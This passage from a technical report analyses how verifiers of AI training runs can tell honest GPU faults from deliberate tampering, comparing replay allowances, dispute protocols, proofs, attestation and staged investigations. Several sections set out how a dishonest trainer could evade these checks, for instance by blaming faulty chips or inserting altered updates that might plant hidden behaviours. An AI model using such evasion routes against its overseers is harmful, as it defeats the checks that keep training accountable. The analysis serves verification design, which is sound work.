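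A better method is to trace each mismatch to a GPU by serial number and count the GPUs rather than the mismatches. In the first example, nine or ten of the 14 mismatches would come from the same GPU, and the other four or five would fit the normal fault rate. The verifier should still test that GPU, because a dishonest trainer could assign all the altered work to one machine.

The verifier can look for more errors from that GPU without replaying whole segments. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each replica runs on 100 GPUs and the trainer has kept all the checkpoints and a hash of each replica's gradient. The verifier can then start from each of the 2,160 checkpoints and recompute only the next step of the replica that includes the suspect GPU. This takes about 600 GPU-hours, compared with 100,000 for one full segment. If the GPU makes an error every ten hours, there is a 45% chance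 that at least one of these steps contains an error.

### The problem of plausible deniability

If verifiers accept hardware faults as an explanation, dishonest trainers can use it too. In a 2026 working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. A mismatch alone does not show whether a cheater, a random bit flip or faulty evaluation software caused it. Cankaya argues that accepting such excuses weakens deterrence, while treating every technical error as a violation would soon destroy the agreement.

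The draft assumes that a cheating state wants to stay hidden. Such a state will be deterred if the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds its expected gain. Suppose the probability of detection is 95% and the penalty is five times the gain. The expected penalty is then 4.75 times the gain, which is enough to deter cheating. But if the verifier accepts the trainer's excuse of a faulty chip in four out of five cases, the expected penalty falls to 0.95 times the gain, which is too small to deter it.

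A verification scheme can also fail to account for honest faults. Liu and Sharma prove that their check accepts every run that has no invalid updates, and they define an update as invalid if its recorded result differs from what the declared procedure would give. SDC can produce such an update, so the proof does not guarantee that an honest trainer with a defective GPU will pass.

Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on an investigation that always attributes a mismatch to either technical error or malice, but does not specify how it would work. No investigation can do this every time, because a transient fault, a very rare defect and a small deliberate change can each leave one wrong value that never appears again. The rules therefore also need to allow for unexplained mismatches.

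### Making false excuses harder

Preserving suspect GPUs lets the verifier test the trainer's explanation. The example run would have 61 to 111 incidents. At the AEGIS ratio of 13 GPUs for every 18 incidents, these would involve about 44 to 80 GPUs, or less than 0.1% of the cluster. Keeping them takes few resources compared with the replays. If a fault went unnoticed, the trainer must be able to find the GPU by its serial number after the verifier has traced the mismatch.

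Zheng and colleagues recommend keeping the workload that triggered an alert so that engineers can replay it to confirm a rare fault. A GPU that passes may be worth testing again after months of heavy use, since the error rates of defective GPUs at ByteDance usually rose over time. A GPU left unused may not deteriorate in the same way.

If the trainer has recorded in advance which GPU did which work, it can't later blame an altered result on a faulty GPU that didn't produce it. If one GPU in a thousand is defective, the GPU recorded for a deliberately altered result has only a 0.1% chance of being defective. A trainer could assign the altered work to a GPU it already knows is faulty, but it would then have to explain why it kept using that GPU, and all the altered results would come from one or a few machines.

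A limit on unexplained mismatches works better than a limit on all mismatches. If tests on preserved GPUs confirm 70% of accidental faults, an average of only 1.5 out of five accidental mismatches would remain unexplained.

| Rule for 100 replays | Honest trainers who fail | Detected when 2% of segments are altered | Detected when 10% of segments are altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| at most nine mismatches | 3% | 15% | 93% |
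| at most four unexplained mismatches | 2% | 27% | 99% |

These figures assume that the trainer cannot get the tests to confirm any of its false excuses. The second rule also does less harm to an honest trainer with one very faulty GPU, because a single confirmed defect can explain most of the trainer's mismatches.

Further sampling helps if the first sample is ambiguous, but detecting a small amount of tampering this way takes many replays. To distinguish a trainer who altered 2% of the segments from an honest one with a 5% fault rate, the verifier would need to replay about 1,700 of the run's 2,160 segments for error rates of 5% in each direction. If the verifier counts only unexplained mismatches, about 650 replays would be enough, but that is still 30% of the original computation. When several mismatches involve the same GPU, recomputing selected steps on that GPU's replica takes far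 less computation.

### What a dishonest trainer could gain

A trainer who altered 2% of the segments in the example run would have changed 43 of them. A sample of 100 would include at least one altered segment 87% of the time, so the trainer would usually have to explain away a wrong value, for instance by blaming a faulty chip.

How much a dishonest trainer could gain depends mainly on how far the verifier traces each mismatch. If the verifier accepts a hardware fault as the explanation for an entire segment, the trainer could skip all 43 segments and use the cluster for something else. That would free 4.3 million GPU-hours, about a fifth of what Meta used in 54 days of training Llama 3.

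If the verifier accepts only faults that it can trace to one wrong output, the trainer has to do nearly all of the declared work and can only use the altered outputs to influence the model. The optimizer limits this influence when the change affects a gradient. With the Adam settings from the earlier example, even an extremely large false gradient immediately moves a weight by only about 3.2 normal steps. The total movement rises to about 32 normal steps as the running average fades.

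Even if the trainer used one false gradient for each of the 61 to 111 incidents expected in an honest run, together they would move the weights only as far as about 2,000 to 3,500 normal steps, less than 0.5% of the run's 777,600 steps. Gradient clipping would usually reduce the effect further. A change made directly to the stored weights has no such limit, so a verifier should demand stronger evidence that a hardware fault caused a wrong weight than that one caused a wrong gradient.

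Nobody has measured whether such a small share of carefully chosen updates could give a language model a forbidden ability or a hidden behavior. A few thousand well-chosen steps could have a disproportionate effect, especially near the end of training, when fewer updates remain to undo them. Until someone tests this, verifiers cannot assume that cheating is harmless just because it is as rare as the faults of honest hardware.

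## What verification rules should do with an honest fault

Even a thorough investigation will leave some honest mismatches unexplained, so the parties have to decide in advance how to treat them. Most published verification schemes would reject an honest trainer whose chip made an uncorrected error, and few of the papers describing them discuss the problem. A fairer rule would excuse faults that the trainer can trace and allow a small number of unexplained mismatches. A larger number would lead to an investigation before a verdict.

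### Dispute protocols

In Verde, the procedure for settling disputes between trainers who ran the same job, the referee treats a wrong output as proof of dishonesty. This is justified only if honest trainers always get identical bits, as Arun and colleagues assume. The paper makes no provision for hardware errors. It comes closest when it recommends a pool of trainers who are unlikely to collude or "suffer related faults", as trainers that share a data center might.

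An honest trainer with a defective chip can lose a dispute before the referee recomputes anything. The trainer must repeat the disputed step and send records whose combined hash matches the checkpoint hash it sent earlier. If the fault does not recur, the new records give a different hash and fail this test.

Large runs make the problem worse because Verde compares the end results of whole runs. Suppose two honest trainers each do the example run on 100,000 GPUs and catch 99% of their incidents. Each run still contains 0.6 to 1.1 errors on average, so the two models differ in 70% to 89% of cases, and each time the referee calls an honest trainer dishonest. The trainer whose error came first loses, even if the other trainer's model contains a later error, because the search stops at the first difference.

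The referee should therefore decide only which output is right. A client who just wants a correct model needs nothing more, and a verifier can investigate separately whether the losing party cheated.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues keeps the model secret. At every step, the trainer publishes hashes of six intermediate results per layer. The verifier later picks a step, and the trainer repeats it from stored weights and proves that the values match the published hashes and follow from the declared operations.

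A step with a hardware error usually has no such proof. When the trainer repeats the step on a healthy GPU, it gets the right values, but it has already published the hash of the wrong ones. The trainer can't prove even the unaffected numbers in the same result, because the published hash is the root of a Merkle tree, and the proof for any one number uses hashes that together cover all the others. If any of the other numbers has changed, the proof no longer leads to the published root.

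A trainer who saved the wrong result could still match the hash, and whether the check caught the error would then depend on which entries were sampled. The proof covers 4,605 randomly chosen entries of a matrix product. In a product of 2,048 by 16,384 numbers, a single wrong entry has a 0.014% chance of being sampled, but if 1% of the entries were wrong, the sample would almost certainly include at least one of them.

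Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list telling SDC from deliberate changes as one of 13 open problems. Their argument that an honest trainer will pass assumes bit-for-bit determinism, which SDC breaks. They expect 100 to 1,000 SDC events in a run of about ten million GPU-hours, citing studies of CPUs, whereas the Llama 3 and AEGIS rates imply only three to five. They also suggest looking for statistical tests that identify SDC by its random, memoryless pattern, but in production a few defective GPUs cause repeated incidents.

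Until someone solves this problem, the design requires the verifier to reject the run if the trainer cannot open a sampled value. The verifier may not draw another sample, because a second draw would let a cheating trainer avoid inconvenient challenges.

The number of honest trainers who would fail depends on how many weights they store. Take a run of ten million GPU-hours and 100,000 steps, of which the verifier checks 1,000, and assume the trainer catches none of its faults. If every challenge to a faulty step fails, there are two cases:

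- If the trainer keeps the weights from every step, 3% to 5% of honest trainers fail. For a model with 405 billion weights, this takes 81 petabytes.
- If the trainer keeps a checkpoint every 360 steps and recomputes the steps in between, 88% to 98% of honest trainers fail. After a fault, the recomputation leads to the correct weights instead of the committed ones, so an average of 180 steps become unprovable.

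The paper permits the second method to save storage, but it works only if the trainer catches nearly all faults.

### Attested hardware

Attestation is a signed record of the software a chip has loaded. Scher and Thiergart describe trusted execution environments, which are protected parts of a processor that can restrict the processor to code both sides have approved. Baker and colleagues propose using AI chips' built-in security features to log traces of the chips' activity for confidential analysis.

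An honest trainer with a defective chip passes an attestation check because the chip is running the approved code. The attestation is valid even if the chip returns 5 for 2 times 3. Attestation therefore cannot show that the weights are right, but it can help explain a mismatch. If approved code produced a wrong value and the verifier has ruled out a software bug, a hardware fault is the most likely cause.

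This reasoning depends on the security of the chip. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by the most capable states. A state that could forge attestations could use them to support a false claim of hardware failure.

Baker and colleagues discuss hardware errors only for the case where a verifier repeats the work of a finished model. They recommend repeating computations that show large discrepancies and, if necessary, monitoring hardware health and using ECC memory. The hardware records of defective GPUs at ByteDance looked normal, so repeating the computation on a different chip is the most useful of these measures.

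### Checks with a tolerance

SciCheck re-executes a sample of segments from a training run and rejects the whole run if the discrepancy in any one of them exceeds the tolerance. Smaller faults pass. Nguyen and colleagues attributed wrongful rejections of honest runs to GPU kernels that are not bit-reproducible, and did not consider faulty chips.

A scientist whose run is rejected may submit a new one, but a public ledger keeps the earlier verdict. Retraining is a mild penalty for the models tested, which took 6 to 25 seconds to train at the size used for timing. At $2 per GPU-hour, the price that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume, repeating the example run would cost $432 million. Retries also help cheaters. A trainer who fabricates a tenth of the segments passes a check of ten randomly drawn segments about 35% of the time, but has a 72% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

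Raising the tolerance to spare honest trainers would let more fabrication through. In one test by Nguyen and colleagues, a forger computed only the first 35 steps of a 50-step segment. The segment passed because its error of 0.58 was below the tolerance of 0.65.

### A design that leads to an investigation

Under Cankaya's draft, a trainer fails the challenge if it cannot supply data that match a committed hash. If the data match but the recomputation gives a different result, an investigation follows. An honest trainer with a defective GPU would therefore be investigated, but one whose storage had corrupted the saved data would fail outright, so trainers under such a rule should keep a second copy of the data.

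At least three computers from different suppliers check each result, and any disagreement between them also leads to an investigation. This helps to separate faults in the checkers from faults in the trainer's hardware.

| Design | What happens to an honest trainer with an uncorrected fault | Treatment of hardware faults |
|---|---|---|
| Verde | loses the dispute | none |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | fails if the verifier picks an affected step | listed as an open problem |
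| Attestation | passes | discussed by Baker and colleagues only for finished models |
| SciCheck | passes if the error is below the tolerance | none |
| Cankaya's draft | faces an investigation | recognized, but without a procedure |

### How many mismatches to allow

The table compares three limits for 100 replays of hourly segments at the AEGIS rate. As before, it assumes that tests confirm 70% of accidental faults and none of a cheater's false excuses. The cheater alters 2% of the segments.

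| Limit | Honest trainers who fail if they catch none of their faults | Honest trainers who fail if they catch 90% | Cheaters detected if they catch none | Cheaters detected if they catch 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no mismatches | 99.4% | 40% | 99.9% | 92% |
| at most one unexplained mismatch | 44% | 1% | 86% | 63% |
| at most four unexplained mismatches | 2% | almost none | 27% | 7% |

Allowing no mismatches leaves the least room for cheating, but it is fair only to trainers who catch about 99% of their faults. Allowing four mismatches suits trainers who catch none. If trainers catch 90%, allowing four would let 93% of these cheaters pass, and allowing one works much better.

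A trainer could therefore gain a larger allowance by claiming that its fault detection is poor. To prevent this, the parties can require a minimum standard of detection and set the allowance at what a trainer who just meets it would need.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), which studies how to detect hidden training from the current GPUs draw, also recommends judging alerts against the expected number of false alarms. It advises testing a monitor on new examples of declared work as well as on new attacks. For replay, the parties could run honest jobs on GPUs known to be defective and count the mismatches before they set the allowance.

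Even a small allowance for unexplained mismatches can cover a lot of computation. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which a data center shows that it has too few unverified chip-hours left for a violation. With one unexplained mismatch in 100 replays, up to about 5% of the run's segments could have the same problem (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Counting those segments as unverified would add about ten million GPU-hours to the data center's unverified total. With four mismatches, it would add about 19 million, nearly as much as Meta used in 54 days of training Llama 3. The verifier should therefore trace each mismatch to a single output where possible and confirm the rest of the segment, even if the cause remains unknown.

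### Requiring fault reports in advance

A rule could require the trainer to report faults before the verifier draws segments, but this would not be enough on its own, because honest trainers cannot report faults they have not noticed. If every unreported mismatch counted as a violation, 40% of honest trainers would fail even if they caught and reported 90% of their faults.

Advance reports work better alongside an allowance. A fault would count against the allowance unless the trainer reported and corrected it in time or later tests confirmed it. The verifier should still test some of the reports, since a dishonest trainer could invent them. The main burden on honest trainers is detecting the faults, which slowed training by 0.9% to 2.4% at ByteDance.

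Reporting a fault should not be too burdensome for the trainer. If every report led to a long investigation, trainers would have a reason to look less carefully for faults.

### What it costs to recompute after a late discovery

The most thorough remedy is to return to the last good checkpoint and repeat everything after it. Suppose a trainer uses G GPUs, saves a checkpoint every s hours and discovers a fault d hours after it occurred. The average cost in GPU-hours is

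G × (d + s/2).

The table applies this to the example run, with hourly checkpoints and a price of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Time until discovery | GPU-hours to repeat | Cost | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 58,000 | $0.1 million | 0.03% |
| 1 hour | 150,000 | $0.3 million | 0.07% |
| 1 day | 2.5 million | $5 million | 1.1% |
| 1 week | 17 million | $34 million | 7.8% |
| End of the run (45 days on average) | 108 million | $216 million | 50% |

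These figures are for one fault. If the trainer discovered each of the 61 to 111 expected incidents after five minutes, it would repeat 1.6% to 3% of the run in total. More frequent checkpoints would reduce the repeated work. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose keeping the weights of the latest 100 steps, which would cover about 17 minutes of the example run. If the trainer also kept the optimizer state, it could restart just before the fault, and a five-minute delay would waste only about 8,000 GPU-hours.

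The trainer cannot save computation by repeating only the damaged segment. In the earlier toy run, the trainer committed 1.75 after the first segment instead of the correct 1.60. If it replaced only that value, the second segment would no longer match, because running it from 1.60 gives 1.46 and the trainer committed 1.55.

Repeating a large part of the run also creates new faults. Half of the example run would contain about 31 to 56 incidents on average, so a trainer with poor detection would be very unlikely to get a clean run.

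When a fault is discovered late, it is usually better to correct the record and keep the weights. The trainer declares which output was wrong, and the verifier inserts that output into the replay to check the rest of the segment.

The parties could choose between recomputing the work and correcting the record based on how much work would have to be repeated. If they required recomputation whenever it took less than 0.1% of the run, the trainer would have to repeat the work for faults discovered within about 100 minutes. For faults discovered later, the trainer would correct the record unless the verifier had reason to think the change gave the model a forbidden ability. A dishonest trainer could try to pass off an altered output as a fault discovered late, so the verifier should still ask for evidence of a hardware fault.

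### What writers on AI agreements propose

Baker and colleagues devote an appendix to findings that neither prove nor rule out a violation. They suggest five responses, in order of severity:

1. The verifier asks for clarification. A permanent commission of experts from both sides can help, as studies of arms control have recommended.
2. The verifier investigates the suspicious area more closely, for example by drawing more samples. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly responds to some unclear findings by repeating a nuclear facility's whole inventory.
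3. The verifier uses more intrusive methods than the agreement normally permits.
4. In extreme cases, the verifier demands that the trainer turn off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation.
5. The enforcing parties impose part of a penalty, or a full penalty with some probability, to deter a trainer from combining many ambiguous violations into a serious one.

The first two responses suit hardware faults well. Baker and colleagues argue that the cost of a closer investigation also gives the trainer a reason to be careful. With hardware faults, a trainer who invests in fault detection would avoid some of that cost.

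Turning off the cluster could do harm. Stopping 100,000 GPUs for a day would cost $4.8 million, and some faults disappear for weeks after a restart. If a pause is necessary, the trainer should first test the suspect GPU and save the test results.

Partial penalties are fairer if trainers catch most of their faults. Under the earlier assumptions, an honest trainer who catches 90% has an average of 0.15 unexplained mismatches in 100 replays, while a cheater who alters 2% of the segments has about 2.1. With a penalty for each unexplained mismatch, the cheater's total penalty would be about 14 times the honest trainer's. If neither catches any faults, it would be only 2.3 times as large.

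Scher and Thiergart do not cover enforcement, but they stress that physical access can often replace technical checks that are not yet ready. To investigate a suspected hardware fault, inspectors could watch the trainer test the GPU and interview the technicians who removed it.

Cankaya wants the investigation to proceed in agreed stages, each with more disclosure than the last, until investigators attribute the mismatch to error or malice. The draft also calls for tests to identify common false alarms and their causes before the system goes into use. It leaves open what an investigation should involve, describing this as partly a political question.

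### An escalation sequence and what it discloses

A trainer may have good reasons not to explain a mismatch fully. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that after a false alarm, a developer may not want to reveal its real workload to prove its innocence. The investigation should therefore start with the steps that reveal the least.

| Step | Purpose | What the verifier learns |
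|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeat the replay on other machines | to rule out faults in the verifier's hardware | whether the results match |
| 2. Request settings and fault reports | to find configuration changes and known faults | software versions, serial numbers and failure dates |
| 3. Compare stored hashes | to find the first kernel with a different output | parts of the model's structure, such as the number of layers |
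| 4. Recompute that kernel | to establish which output is wrong | a verdict, if the work happens in a closed environment |
| 5. Test the suspect GPU at the trainer's site | to look for a lasting fault | whether and how the GPU fails |
| 6. Examine the GPU in a laboratory | to look for physical damage | details of the chip, but no model data if the trainer wiped its memory |
| 7. Let people inspect code and records | to resolve serious remaining suspicion | possibly trade secrets |

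The fourth step could reveal part of the model if the verifier received the kernel's inputs directly. In a model with 405 billion weights, one matrix of 16,384 by 16,384 weights contains 0.07% of the total. The auditing environment in Cankaya's draft avoids this by sitting inside the trainer's facility, having no outside network connection and releasing only results in an agreed format.

Even the results can reveal too much. The positions of 1,000 wrong numbers in a 2,048 by 16,384 output would take about three kilobytes, and Baker and colleagues warn that results of this size could leak algorithms or small amounts of data. The environment could instead report the answers to a few agreed yes-or-no questions, such as whether the wrong numbers form a regular grid or resemble earlier errors by the same GPU.

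*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that a language model at the trainer's site could review kernel logs and usage statistics, running either on the monitored hardware or on separate secure hardware. When a hardware fault is suspected, the model should run on separate hardware, since a defective GPU could also corrupt the review.

The order of the fifth and sixth steps matters because wiping the memory and moving the GPU can make a fault disappear. Standard tests expose nothing about the model, but they miss most defective GPUs, so the test should run the original workload in the trainer's facility. A GPU that passes a laboratory test may still be faulty, because the laboratory may not recreate production conditions.

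For the last step, Baker and colleagues suggest starting with the trainer's own employees, who already have access to the relevant information. The verifier's staff would see the code, ending its confidentiality, only if this failed.

The trainer also needs protection from a dishonest verifier. A device in the auditing environment could leak information by deliberately returning wrong results, and Cankaya estimates that each such fault can leak one bit. The draft therefore proposes an agreed limit on the number of faults, above which further faults raise suspicion. The leak is somewhat larger if the device can choose which replays fail, because up to four failures among 100 replays allow about 4.1 million combinations, or 22 bits. This is far too little to steal the weights, but enough to answer several yes-or-no questions about the model.

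The parties should also agree on when the investigation ends. If the first six steps do not explain a mismatch, it should count toward the allowance, and the verifier should proceed to the last step or to penalties only when the trainer exceeds the allowance. Baker and colleagues note that when a trainer refuses an agreed step, an agreement could presume a violation or define the refusal itself as a procedural violation. The second option is fairer to a trainer who has lost the suspect GPU, because the loss breaks the rules on keeping evidence but does not show that the declaration was false.
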